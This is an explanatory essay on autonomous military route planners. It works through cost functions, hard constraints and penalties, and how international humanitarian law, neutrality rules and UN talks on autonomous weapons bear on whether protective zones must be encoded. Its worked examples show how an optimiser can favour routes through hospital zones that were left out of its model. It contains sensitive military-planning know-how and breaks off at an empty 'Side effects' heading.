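# Whether protective constraints must be encoded as objectives in autonomous route planning for military systems

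## What does an autonomous route planner compute?

A route planner is software that chooses a path for a vehicle from a start to a goal, before a mission or during it. Militaries use route planners for uncrewed ground vehicles, aircraft and boats. Besides time and distance, these planners usually account for where enemy sensors could detect the vehicle and where enemy weapons could destroy it. The output may be a line on a commander's screen, a file of waypoints that an operator loads into a control station, or a path that the vehicle follows without a driver.

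Law and policy also limit where military vehicles may go. An armed force may have agreed to keep its supply traffic out of a zone around a hospital, or a neutral state may have closed its airspace. A protective constraint is such a limit that protects civilians, the wounded, relief work, cultural property or neutral states. It can change the planner's choice only if the calculation includes it, and how it can be included depends on what the planner computes.

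### From terrain to a graph

An autonomous route planner first divides the map into pieces. *ARGUS* (Soares and Grilo, 2025) describes a planner for military ground vehicles that lays a grid of square cells over the terrain, for example 25 metres on a side, and treats the centre of each cell as a node. A link joins two neighbouring nodes unless an obstacle lies between them. Each link has a numerical weight. For travel time, the weight is the distance divided by the speed the vehicle can reach on that slope and surface, so a link through dense scrub has a higher weight than an equally long link on asphalt. The test area, 30 square kilometres of a Portuguese military training ground, became a graph of more than 46,000 nodes.

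On a graph, the best route is the chain of links from start to goal with the lowest total cost. Five nodes are enough to show the search. Suppose a cargo drone must fly from a depot S to a forward position G, by way of some of the waypoints A, B and C:

| Link | Minutes |
|---|---|
| S–A | 10 |
| S–B | 4 |
| B–A | 3 |
| B–C | 10 |
| A–G | 6 |
| C–G | 5 |

Dijkstra's algorithm, the classic method, works outward from the start. It stores the lowest cost found so far for each node, takes the unfinished node with the lowest cost, and checks whether going through that node lowers the cost of reaching any neighbour. From S, waypoint A costs 10 and B costs 4. The algorithm takes B first and finds that going through B lowers the cost of A to 7 and reaches C at 14. It takes A next and reaches G at 13. The only unfinished waypoint, C, already costs 14, so no route through it can cost less than 13,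 and the search ends with S–B–A–G. The alternatives, S–A–G and S–B–C–G, cost 16 and 19.

A* adds an estimate of the remaining cost, such as the time needed to fly straight to the destination at top speed, to the cost so far, and explores the nodes with the lowest total first. It finds the same lowest-cost route as Dijkstra's algorithm as long as the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost. In a maze benchmark that Soares and Grilo reproduce, both methods found the same path, but A* expanded 323 nodes and Dijkstra's algorithm expanded 738. Running times were about equal on such a small maze, but expanding fewer nodes matters on large maps.

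### Objective, hard constraint and penalty

Write r for a route, R for the set of allowed routes and J(r) for the cost of a route. The general problem is then

minimise J(r) over all r in R.

J is the objective, or cost function: the number the planner tries to make as small as possible. A hard constraint is a condition that every acceptable route must meet, whatever the cost, and the hard constraints together fix which routes belong to R. Bae, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Aware Mesh Refinement Method by Reachability Set Envelope of Curvature Bounded Paths*, use the standard notation, in which the software minimises J subject to h(z) ≥ 0, where z is the state of the vehicle; they mention no-fly zones as one application. For a circular no-fly zone with centre c and radius ρ, the condition on the aircraft's position x is

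‖x − c‖ − ρ ≥ 0,

which means that the distance to the centre, minus the radius, must not be negative. With a radius of 3 kilometres, a position 5 kilometres from the centre gives 2 and passes. A position 1 kilometre from the centre gives −2 and fails, and no saving in fuel or time alters that. A graph search can enforce the condition by deleting every link that enters the zone. If the deletions leave no chain from S to G, the problem is infeasible: no route meets all the hard constraints.

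A penalty is an amount added to the objective when a route breaks a rule. The planner then minimises J(r) + p·v(r), where p is the size of the penalty and v(r) is 1 if the route enters the no-fly zone and 0 if it does not. The planner can still choose a route through the zone if that route saves more than p elsewhere. Suppose the no-fly zone in the example lies across the link B–A. A hard constraint removes that link, and the best remaining route is S–A–G at 16 minutes. A penalty of 2 minutes raises S–B–A–G from 13 to 15, so the drone still flies through the zone. A penalty of 5 minutes raises it to 18, so the planner chooses S–A–G.

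Working planners combine hard constraints with finite penalties. Shehadeh and Kůdela (2025), in *Benchmarking global optimization techniques for unmanned aerial vehicle path planning*, assign an infinite penalty to any waypoint outside the permitted altitudes, but a penalty of 10,000 to any path segment that crosses a threat such as a radar or missile site. They kept the threat penalty finite because some algorithms would otherwise search endlessly on a map almost covered by threats. They also set it higher than the total for any route that avoids every threat, so users can tell that a route with a total over 10,000 crosses at least one.

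### What goes into the cost

Military objectives usually combine travel time, fuel, the chance of detection and the chance of loss. Shehadeh and Kůdela note that path length is often used as a proxy for time and fuel. Danger requires more modelling. In ARGUS, the probability of detection is 1 close to an enemy sensor, falls along a curve as distance grows, and reaches 0 at the limit of the sensor's range. Because intelligence staff seldom know exactly where a sensor is, the software spreads its possible position over many cells and averages the probability of detection across them. It then multiplies the result by a factor for the consequences. *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a simpler scheme, which stores one probability of failure for each cell of a threat map and runs a version of A* that enters dangerous cells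 only when necessary.

A shortest-path search adds weights along the route, but chances of survival multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If a vehicle crosses two cells with a 10 per cent chance of loss in each, it survives both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With each cell weighted at −ln(0.9), about 0.105, the route's total is about 0.211, which converts back to 0.81. If the risks in different cells are independent, the route with the lowest total "log-risk" has the highest chance of survival.

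The planner then uses weights to combine the terms into a single number. In *UGV-Conditioned Multi-UAV Informative Planning on a Shared Exposure Belief* (2026), a ground vehicle's planner minimises T + βE, where T is travel time, E is accumulated exposure to threats, and β converts exposure into minutes. Suppose that in the drone example, with no zone in force, the link A–G has a 10 per cent chance of loss and the other links have none. If the planner counts each percentage point as half a minute, S–B–A–G totals 13 + 5 = 18, which is still the lowest. If it counts each point as a full minute, that route totals 23, and the planner chooses the longer S–B–C–G, which totals 19. Only the weight differs between the two cases. All the terms named so far describe the vehicle and its mission, not harm to anyone else.

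A planner need not put everything into one sum. ARGUS offers a "balanced" mode that weights time against risk, a mode that finds the fastest route under a cap on the risk in any cell, and a mode that finds the safest route within a time budget. Soares and Grilo ran all three between the same two points:

| Setting | Distance | Time (min:s) | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, all weight on safety | 13.17 km | 132:41 | 36.27% |
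| Balanced, all weight on speed | 4.45 km | 19:44 | 0.00% |
| Fastest, risk cap 0.50 | 6.62 km | 24:03 | 0.04% |
| Fastest, risk cap 0.15 | 13.17 km | 132:41 | 36.27% |
| Safest within 30 minutes | 6.62 km | 29:59 | 2.29% |
| Safest within 40 minutes | 8.64 km | 39:59 | 12.06% |

The percentages are better evidence of how the routes rank than of how many vehicles would return. The safest route has a log-risk of 20.28, which under the published formula would mean a near-zero chance of survival, so there must be some rescaling between the log-risk and the reported percentage. The cap of 0.15 produced exactly the all-safety route, possibly through the fallback that Soares and Grilo report took over when an overly strict cap left no direct path. If so, the cap was no longer working as a hard constraint.

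Time budgets make the search much harder. *APULSE* (Soares and Grilo, 2025) treats the problem as a "resource-constrained shortest path", which is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is both exact and fast on every large case. Its solver sorts partial routes into narrow time intervals and keeps only the least risky one for each node and interval, which makes it faster but slightly less exact. On the largest test in the ARGUS work, the solver took between 1 and 22 seconds on a laptop, while one established algorithm took 45 to 60 seconds and two others failed to finish within ten minutes.

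### Route, trajectory and steering

A route is a coarse list of cells or waypoints. Trajectory planning turns this list into a timed curve, with speeds and turning circles that the vehicle can physically follow. A controller then adjusts the steering and throttle to keep the vehicle on the curve. *AnyNav* (2025), a planner for off-road driving, chooses the path first and the speeds afterwards, because splitting the problem this way makes it quick enough to solve while the vehicle moves.

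A vehicle can break a rule in one layer even though its software checked that rule in another. Trajectory software commonly tests its constraints at sample points, and Bae and colleagues show how the curve between two permitted points can cross a forbidden region. Their method finds these stretches and adds more points. Shehadeh and Kůdela acknowledge a similar gap in their own model, which checks altitude only at waypoints and so can route a drone into a hilltop between them.

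ARGUS can also replan after departure. When a new threat appears, it recomputes only the affected stretch of the route, inside a window whose size depends on the threat's range and the width of the formation. Soares and Grilo tested this by placing new threats midway along each planned route. On the mission with a 30-minute budget, the repair cut log-risk by 30 per cent but lengthened the trip to about 45 minutes. The software allowed this because the commander sets a separate limit on the extra time a repair may use. The 30-minute limit was therefore a hard constraint only in the original plan, and a limit meant to hold for the whole mission has to be put into the repair routine as well.

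### Optimisers, learned policies and language-model agents

The planners described so far are explicit optimisers. An engineer writes down J and R, a search finds the route, and a reviewer can check the code and map data to see which rules are present.

In reinforcement learning, a program called a policy drives a simulated vehicle through many trial missions and receives a number called the reward after each step, perhaps −1 for every minute and −100 for the loss of the vehicle. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward. In use, the policy takes in the current situation and returns the next move, without needing to compare whole routes. The total reward serves as the objective, except that it is maximised rather than minimised, and engineers can easily include a penalty in it. To enforce a hard constraint, they have to add something else, such as a filter on the moves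 open to the policy, because training on reward makes penalised behaviour rarer without ruling it out.

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to read an instruction in ordinary language, call other software and assemble the results into a plan. A team at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory is connecting language models to a military simulator to automate much of the work of designing and running wargames, according to CSIAC's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis*. An agent with a routing task could call an explicit optimiser in the same way. The optimiser would run the search described above, but the agent would supply the inputs. If the agent left out a closed zone, that zone would not affect the route unless the optimiser already held it.

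### What is in use in 2026

Ukraine now routinely uses uncrewed ground vehicles for resupply. War on the Rocks' *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* reports that the country's ground robots had carried out more than 100,000 front-line missions by 20 August 2026, and that about 95% of robot tasks in one brigade were logistics or evacuation. A battlefield-management platform called Delta plans and tracks the missions. The defence ministry aimed to contract 25,000 more vehicles in the first half of 2026 and wants robots to perform all front-line logistics, according to Military Times' *Ukraine to field 25,000 ground robots in push to replace soldiers* (2026).

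People still do most of the driving of Ukraine's ground robots. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, describes the vehicles as remote-controlled, and War on the Rocks notes that a single mission may need hours of uninterrupted control. UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* described a 2026 supply run as nearly 20 kilometres without human intervention. Censor.NET's more exact account, *93% of route without operator*, reported that the robot drove 93 per cent of the way itself and an operator took over for 1.4 kilometres. Another vehicle had already scanned the route with a laser to build a three-dimensional model, and the robot followed what UA.News, in *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot*, called a predetermined route. The robot recognised the road and steered along it, but did not search for the best route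 as it drove.

ARGUS does perform that search, but it remains a research prototype. During ARTEX 25, a Portuguese Army exercise, the developers exported a planned route to the control software of a remotely operated reconnaissance vehicle. The trial showed that the two programs work together but did not test the routes against an enemy.

Military headquarters now use language models for planning, at a level well above the single vehicle. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose Scale AI to lead Thunderforge, which Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) described as a prototype for large-scale military planning. Its first users were to be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, and DefenseScoop (2025) listed its intended uses as developing campaigns, allocating resources across a theatre and making strategic assessments. By October 2026 both commands were using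 the system throughout, according to a Breaking Defense item that Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised. The same item reported that an unnamed research organisation had found that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster. That figure also appears in the title of a sponsored e-book, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. Without details of who ran the test or how, the figure is only as reliable as a contractor's claim.

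## What does the law forbid on a military route, and does it say how software must comply?

Most of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, concerns attacks. Additional Protocol I (1977) supplements the Geneva Conventions and binds most states, though not the United States. Its Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. The rules on distinguishing soldiers from civilians, limiting incidental harm and taking precautions therefore govern what a force may attack and how. Driving a truckload of ammunition to the front is not an act of violence, so those rules do not determine the truck's route.

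Driving past a hospital is also not unlawful in itself. Article 19 of the First Geneva Convention (1949) requires the parties to a conflict to respect and protect military medical establishments and never to attack them, but it sets no minimum distance for military traffic. On the usual reading, "respect" also rules out interference with medical work, so a column that blocks the only road to the emergency entrance for an hour may breach the duty without attacking the hospital.

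Whether a route is lawful can depend on why the commander chose it. Additional Protocol I forbids a force to use medical units (Article 12) or the presence of civilians (Article 51) to shield military objectives from attack, and a supply convoy is a military objective. A planner that minimises the risk of loss can direct a convoy towards such a shield without anyone intending it. For example, if intelligence staff build the threat map from the places where the enemy has attacked vehicles, and the enemy has held its fire around a hospital, the streets beside the hospital will have the lowest risk on the map and the planner will favour them. Because the rule prohibits attempts to shield, a commander who approves the route without knowing about the hospital probably does not break it, but one who approves it because the hospital deters attack probably does.

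### Rules that limit movement itself

A smaller set of rules applies to vehicles that never open fire. The clearest concerns hospital zones, areas that a state sets aside to shelter the wounded and sick. Article 23 of the First Geneva Convention allows the parties to a conflict to recognise each other's zones by agreement, and a draft agreement is annexed to the Convention. Under Article 5 of the draft, nobody may use a zone's lines of communication or means of transport to move military personnel or material, "even in transit". The article has no exception for urgency or military necessity, so a ground robot loaded with ammunition may not take a short cut through the zone.

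The ban binds only parties that adopt the draft, and Article 23 lets them amend it. It covers the zone's roads, railways and vehicles but does not mention the airspace above them. Read literally, it does not prohibit a drone from crossing at 200 metres, so parties that want to keep drones out should add a clause. The draft also requires zones to be far from military objectives, so a zone that complies is unlikely to be on the best supply route, at least until the front moves.

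The 1954 Hague Convention on cultural property restricts military transit. Article 8 allows states to place a limited number of centres containing monuments under "special protection", provided that nobody uses them for military purposes. It counts any movement of military personnel or material through a centre, even in transit, as military use. Once a centre is on an international register, Article 9 bars the parties from using it or its surroundings for military purposes.

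Under Article 11, however, a centre can lose its immunity in exceptional cases of unavoidable military necessity, for as long as the necessity lasts. Only an officer commanding a force the size of a division or larger, usually more than 10,000 soldiers, can establish that necessity. Neither a lieutenant planning a resupply run nor the lieutenant's software can do so.

Few places are on that register. A 1999 protocol to the convention created a separate list for property under "enhanced protection". Its Article 12 forbids any use of that property or its immediate surroundings in support of military action, and allows no waiver for military necessity. The protocol does not repeat the 1954 wording on transit, so lawyers could still argue over whether a truck driving past a listed cathedral "uses" its surroundings.

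The plainest prohibition is in Article 2 of Hague Convention V (1907), which forbids belligerents to move troops, or convoys of munitions or supplies, across the territory of a neutral power. Article 5 obliges the neutral power not to allow this, so its permission does not make the crossing lawful. Article 1 also declares neutral territory inviolable, so even if a single small robot is arguably not a "convoy", there is little basis for claiming that it may cross.

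The rules are looser at sea, where the mere passage of belligerent warships through a state's territorial waters does not affect its neutrality (Hague Convention XIII of 1907, Article 10). Other articles forbid belligerents to commit hostile acts in those waters or use them as a base of operations, and let the neutral state restrict entry as long as it treats both sides alike. A planner for an uncrewed boat therefore needs the coastal state's current restrictions as well as the boundary of its waters. It is also uncertain whether the boat counts as a warship, because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly by its crew.

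The wartime rule on neutral airspace rests mainly on custom. Jurists drafted the Hague Rules of Air Warfare in 1923. States never adopted them, but the rules' ban on belligerent military aircraft entering neutral jurisdiction is widely accepted. The San Remo Manual (1994), an expert restatement of the law of naval warfare, contains the same ban, with an exception for aircraft in transit over international straits and archipelagic sea lanes.

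The rule on medical aircraft differs from the others because it protects the vehicle that the planner is routing. Article 36 of the First Geneva Convention covers aircraft used exclusively to carry the wounded, medical staff and medical equipment. A drone that takes ammunition forward and brings a casualty back is therefore not a medical aircraft on the outward leg. The article protects medical aircraft while they fly at heights, at times and on routes that the belligerents have agreed, and it prohibits flights over enemy-held territory unless the parties agree otherwise. Under Additional Protocol I, medical aircraft flying over areas that friendly forces control are protected without an agreement. Elsewhere, a planner that routes the aircraft outside the agreed corridor to save time puts the aircraft's protection at risk.

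Article 57(1) of Additional Protocol I sets the broadest duty, requiring the parties to take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects in the conduct of military operations. Most of the article's other duties apply only to attacks. In its 1987 commentary on the protocol, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) interprets "military operations" as including movements by armed forces with a view to combat. The ICRC also regards the duty as customary law, which would bind states outside the treaty.

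Article 57(1) requires constant care, but the treaty gives no formula for weighing time, risk to soldiers and danger to civilians against one another. Suppose one road takes a column of armoured vehicles through a crowded market in 22 minutes, and another takes it around the town in 25. If nothing else differs, constant care favours the longer road, because a three-minute delay is small compared with the danger of collisions, or of an enemy attack on the column among the stalls. If the enemy has mined the longer road, the answer may change. Article 58 adds a duty to avoid, to the maximum extent feasible, locating military objectives within or near densely populated areas. This duty fits a refuelling stop better than a passing vehicle.

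The wording of these rules sorts them into three types:

| Type | Rule | Source | Exception or qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute ban | No troops or convoys of munitions or supplies across neutral land | Hague Convention V, Art. 2 | None in the article |
| Absolute ban | No military transport on the roads or vehicles of an agreed hospital zone | First Geneva Convention, Annex I, Art. 5 | None, if the parties adopted the draft unamended |
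| Absolute ban | No use of property under enhanced protection in support of military action | 1999 protocol to the Hague Convention, Art. 12 | None, though the meaning of "use" is arguable |
| Ban with exceptions | No military movement through a specially protected cultural centre | 1954 Hague Convention, Arts. 8, 9 and 11 | Unavoidable necessity, established by a commander at division level or above |
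| Ban with exceptions | No belligerent military aircraft in neutral airspace | Custom; San Remo Manual | Transit over straits and archipelagic sea lanes |
| Ban with exceptions | No hostile acts or bases in neutral waters | Hague Convention XIII, Arts. 2, 5, 9 and 10 | Mere passage is lawful unless the neutral state restricts it |
| Ban with exceptions | No medical flights over enemy-held territory | First Geneva Convention, Art. 36 | Agreement between the parties |
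| Duty that needs judgement | Constant care to spare civilians | Additional Protocol I, Art. 57(1) | Depends on the alternatives and the danger |
| Duty that needs judgement | Keep military objectives away from densely populated areas | Additional Protocol I, Art. 58 | "To the maximum extent feasible" |
| Duty that needs judgement | No use of hospitals or civilians as a shield | Additional Protocol I, Arts. 12 and 51 | No exception, but depends on purpose |

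The ban in Hague Convention V is absolute, but applying it requires deciding which states are neutral. That can be disputed, because some governments now claim a right to help the victim of an aggression without giving up neutral status. Route-planning software can only take the decision as an input.

### Limits that come from orders and agreements

Many limits on a military route have no treaty article of their own. Relief corridors are an example. Article 70 of Additional Protocol I obliges the parties to allow rapid and unimpeded passage of relief for civilians and lets them set technical arrangements, but it does not define corridors. The parties agree on a road, the hours and the permitted traffic, often through a relief agency. Whether a route complies can therefore depend on timing. If the parties reserve a road for aid trucks from 08:00 to 14:00, a supply robot would break the agreement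 by reaching it at 13:50 but not at 14:05.

Article 60 of Additional Protocol I gives the force of a treaty to agreements that create demilitarised zones. It forbids the parties to extend military operations into such a zone if doing so would contradict the terms of their agreement. The agreement sets the zone's boundary and the permitted activities, so a planner that had only the treaty text could not apply the prohibition.

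Commanders add their own limits, which can be stricter than the law. A brigade commander may order vehicles to stay 500 metres from every hospital, although IHL sets no such distance. A driver who goes closer disobeys an order without necessarily violating IHL. Headquarters also reserve blocks of airspace for particular users and change these reservations often, sometimes daily. Software can treat an order the same way as a treaty rule when it computes a route, but the two differ in who may waive them. The brigade commander can lift the 500-metre order but not the ban on crossing neutral land.

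### Does any instrument prescribe encoding?

The treaty rules on movement require a result and let the armed force choose the method. A force could comply by deleting links from a planner's graph, by having an officer check each route against a paper map, or by keeping a driver who knows the area. The expert group that states set up under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on particular weapons, made the same assumption when it drafted text on autonomous weapons. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) provides that international humanitarian law applies regardless of the technology in use and imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines".

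**Weapons reviews.** Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article leaves the procedure to each state and lists no features that a system must have. The United States, which is not a party to the protocol, reviews weapons under its own policy.

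An Article 36 review may never cover an unarmed supply robot, because it is hard to call such a robot a weapon. A state could still treat the robot's route planner as part of a means or method of warfare if the planner shapes how the force fights. Even then, reviewers would assess whether the robot can be used lawfully in general, and one that can travel lawfully on nearly every road will pass. Any violation will occur on a particular route on a particular day, perhaps because the route crosses a zone created after the review. A careful reviewer could make approval conditional on the software's ability to accept new closed zones, but Article 36 does not require this.

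**US policy.** The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 (2023), on autonomy in weapon systems, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time and a geographic area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. The directive goes further into design than the treaty rules on movement, none of which both sets a spatial limit and prescribes what a machine must do when it cannot keep to it. But it does not dictate whether engineers put the area into an objective, a hard constraint or a separate check.

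However, the limit applies to engagements, and the directive excludes unarmed platforms. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) quotes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, which covers systems that "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. A robot that only delivers food and ammunition does not select or engage targets.

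Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes human supervision and limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use, such as allowing use only in places without civilians. In November 2026, it again urged states to adopt binding rules along these lines, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

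Limits on a weapon's area and duration of operation, such as ten square kilometres for thirty minutes, would restrict where it can go. Their purpose is to let the user foresee where the weapon may apply force. They would not specify which roads it must avoid within that area.

### The UN expert group's text

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the 1980 convention for more than a decade. Several provisions in the 18 December 2025 version of the rolling text would affect routes. Under these provisions, states should limit the duration and geographical scope of a weapon's operation, restrict it to "a defined perimeter", and ensure that it cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention and that someone can deactivate it in time.

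A perimeter marks where a weapon may operate, whereas most protective constraints mark where a vehicle may not go. If a commander draws the perimeter around a district that contains an agreed hospital zone, a route through the zone stays within the perimeter. The commander would have to exclude the zone to rule out that route. The text also leaves open how to enforce the perimeter. A force could rely on an operator watching a screen, a fuel tank small enough to limit the weapon's range, or a geofence, which is a mapped boundary that software prevents the vehicle from crossing.

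ARGUS can replan a route after departure, and how the clause on mission parameters applies to that depends on what counts as a parameter. If the route is a parameter, an armed vehicle would need a person's approval for any significant detour. If the parameters are only the destination and the perimeter, it could reroute freely within them.

Türkiye took the permissive view on the last day of the group's September 2026 session. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, its delegate understood paragraph 36D of the draft report to allow autonomous functions, including navigation, within mission parameters that a human had already authorised. That paragraph appears to be a later version of the December clause. No other delegation responded before the chair suspended the meeting, so the statement is only weak evidence of other delegations' positions.

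The December text came closest to a rule on encoding where it required states to take its prohibitions and measures into account in the design, development and use of these weapons. Engineers would have had to meet that requirement, but could have done so in many ways. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told a preparatory committee of the convention. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the references to design and development had been removed by then. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text.

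According to Human Rights Watch, the report also dropped its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and narrowed its scope from international law as a whole to IHL. The reference to traceability would have supported keeping mission records. Many lawyers treat the law of neutrality as separate from IHL. Read strictly, the narrower text may therefore not cover a weapon's flight through neutral airspace, although the flight would still violate the law of neutrality.

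The provision on legal reviews seems to have become firmer. The December text recommended reviews, using "should", but in the September session Türkiye listed the paragraph on reviews among those that used "must". Türkiye added that it would apply the paragraph only to the extent of its existing obligations. It is not bound by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I because it is not a party to the protocol.

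Developers could also use UN material without waiting for a treaty. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has compiled a compendium of scenarios in which forces might use autonomous weapons, in wars between states and in civil wars. Each scenario comes with questions about IHL, and UNIDIR ran four workshops on them for delegates during the September session, according to the meeting page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. A related field manual covers air, land and sea. Engineers could turn such scenarios into test cases for a planner, but the material is meant to guide legal analysis and does not require anyone to encode anything.

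### What the Review Conference decided

At the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years, but the conference produced no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, and Anews reports that a binding protocol remains an option.

Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed a stronger proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the protocol had become "an instrument" by the last night, first with binding and non-binding elements and then with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that last phrase and to "negotiate", and both were gone by 3:30 in the morning. Løvold publishes with Lex International,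 a group that advocates a treaty, and part of his account relies on what delegates said in the corridors. Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, confirms the main point, that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Support for a treaty is broad. The ICRC pointed to a UN General Assembly resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so any one party can block a text. The decision means that the process will probably produce no binding rule on software before 2028. Any such rule will apply to lethal autonomous weapons, which may not include most military vehicles that plan their own routes.

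### Does an unarmed route planner count as an autonomous weapon?

The December 2025 text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention in those tasks. The June 2026 version, which Sari quotes, differs little. Both versions require at least one weapon, so an unarmed supply robot falls outside the description even if it chooses its whole route. Carrying ammunition as cargo should not change that, because the ammunition is not integrated with the robot's software and the robot cannot fire it.

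Route-planning software on a headquarters laptop is not an autonomous weapon either. Sari separates autonomous weapons from decision-support systems, which give people assessments and recommendations but apply no force themselves. A program that proposes a supply route to a commander is decision support in this sense. The distinction matters legally because autonomous weapons are subject to the rules on weapons, and software that only gives advice is not itself a weapon.

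Armed vehicles are harder to classify. The group's chair recorded in September that the description depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered and rejected wording based on a system's purpose or primary function. On the chair's reading, a ground robot that mainly hauls water is still an autonomous weapon if it has a gun turret that can find and shoot targets by itself. If the turret can fire only when an operator picks the target, the robot is outside the category, however independently it drives.

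The case for including the route planner is strongest with a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles over an area, looks for a type of target and dives on it. If an operator sends one to find enemy air-defence vehicles within ten square kilometres, the search path affects which vehicle the drone finds first, and so which one it hits. The planner is part of the weapon here, and limits on area, duration and perimeter would apply to it directly.

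Such a case also affects when people must do the legal checking. Under Article 57(2) of Additional Protocol I, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that the operator must complete this verification before launch. He argues that the duty applies to the particular object the weapon selects, so nobody can fully discharge it at launch, before the drone has found that object. In his view the duty continues during the flight, which leads to the separate dispute over whether machines may make legal judgements.

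The duty of constant care works similarly for moving vehicles, although Sari's argument covers only targets. A route that was lawful at departure may cross a relief corridor that the parties agreed on an hour later. Article 57(1) requires care throughout an operation, so a force that can send its vehicles new instructions has a good reason to do so.

The rules on movement apply to unarmed vehicles whether or not states classify the vehicles' software as part of a weapon. If a supply robot carries ammunition along a road inside an agreed hospital zone, the state that sent it has broken the agreement, and the planner's lack of data on the zone is not a defence. Whether an individual officer is also to blame depends on what that officer knew and could have checked.

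## Why does an optimiser ignore a rule it was not given?

A route planner discards the routes outside the allowed set R and ranks the rest by the objective J. Suppose neither R nor J accounts for an agreed hospital zone. Two routes with the same travel time and risk then get the same score, even if one crosses the zone and the other goes around it. The planner has to break the tie, perhaps by keeping the route it found first. If the route through the zone is six seconds faster and equally risky, the planner chooses it.

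Let z(r) be 1 if route r enters the zone and 0 otherwise. If J and R depend only on time and risk, then changing z(r) while time and risk stay the same changes neither J nor R. The rule against entering the zone is an omitted constraint, meaning that it applies to the mission but is not represented in the planner. Omitting it has the same effect as setting the penalty for entry to zero, so any reduction in time or risk, however small, is enough to justify a route through the zone.

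### Three routes for a supply convoy

Suppose an uncrewed convoy has to carry ammunition to a forward position, and the planner minimises

J = minutes + 500 × probability of loss.

Each percentage point of risk then costs as much as five minutes. Three routes are available:

| Route | Enters the hospital zone? | Minutes | Probability of loss | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 40 | 2% | 40 + 10 = 50 |
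| B | No | 55 | 4% | 55 + 20 = 75 |
| C | No | 70 | 3% | 70 + 15 = 85 |

The planner picks route A by a margin of 25. That route is unlawful if the parties to the conflict have adopted the draft agreement annexed to the First Geneva Convention. But the planner's data contain only minutes and probabilities, and by those measures A is the best route.

Changing the weight on risk would not help. Above a weight of 1,500, route C overtakes route B, but A stays first at any weight because it is both the fastest and the safest of the three. A commander who tells the software to be more cautious still gets route A, which is the safest for the vehicles but goes through the zone. A better search algorithm would not help either, because it would only find A more quickly.

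The reported cost gives no warning. The lowest cost over a large set of routes can never be higher than the lowest cost over a part of that set:

min J(r) over all r in R ≤ min J(r) over those r in R with z(r) = 0.

Here the two sides are 50 and 75. Leaving out a rule therefore never makes the planner's result look worse. If it changes the route, the result looks better, except when the two routes tie. Staff who compared two planners on time and losses alone would prefer the one without the hospital zone.

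The rest of the display may not help the officer who approves the route. The ARGUS prototype shows the commander a route's length, duration and survival probability, maps of risk and land cover, an altitude profile, and the closest distance to each known threat. Soares and Grilo describe no equivalent distance for protected places. An officer looking at such a screen would see no problem with route A unless they already knew about the zone or the background map happened to mark it.

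### Why an undefended zone can attract traffic

In the example, route A happens to be the safest. There is reason to expect this to happen more often than by chance. The argument below is based on how planners compute risk, not on a reported incident.

In ARGUS, risk comes only from threats that intelligence staff have listed, and the software combines the detection probabilities of the separate sensors by the formula

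P = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…

A cell out of range of every listed sensor has a risk of zero. An enemy who honours an agreement on a hospital zone will keep weapons and military sensors out of it. Suppose the zone is a circle with a radius of 3 kilometres, and the enemy has sensors with a range of 2 kilometres all around it. None of them can reach the cells within 1 kilometre of the centre, so those cells add nothing to a route's total risk. If the enemy places more sensors outside the zone, the risk elsewhere rises and the middle of the zone looks safer by comparison.

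As with a threat map built from past attacks, the optimiser is most likely to route through a protected zone when the enemy respects it, because one side's compliance makes it less risky for the other side to violate the zone.

Replanning can also send the convoy into the hospital zone after it has set out on a lawful route. Suppose the convoy takes route B, which avoids the zone, and a new threat appears ahead. If part of the zone lies in the window that the ARGUS repair routine searches, the routine can use the zone's low-risk cells for the detour.

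The effect may be weak in practice. Ambulances and pedestrians slow traffic near a hospital, so routes past it take longer. Zones that meet the draft agreement's siting rule will seldom lie near a useful supply road. How often a planner would favour a protected place depends on the map, and nobody appears to have measured it.

### Side effects

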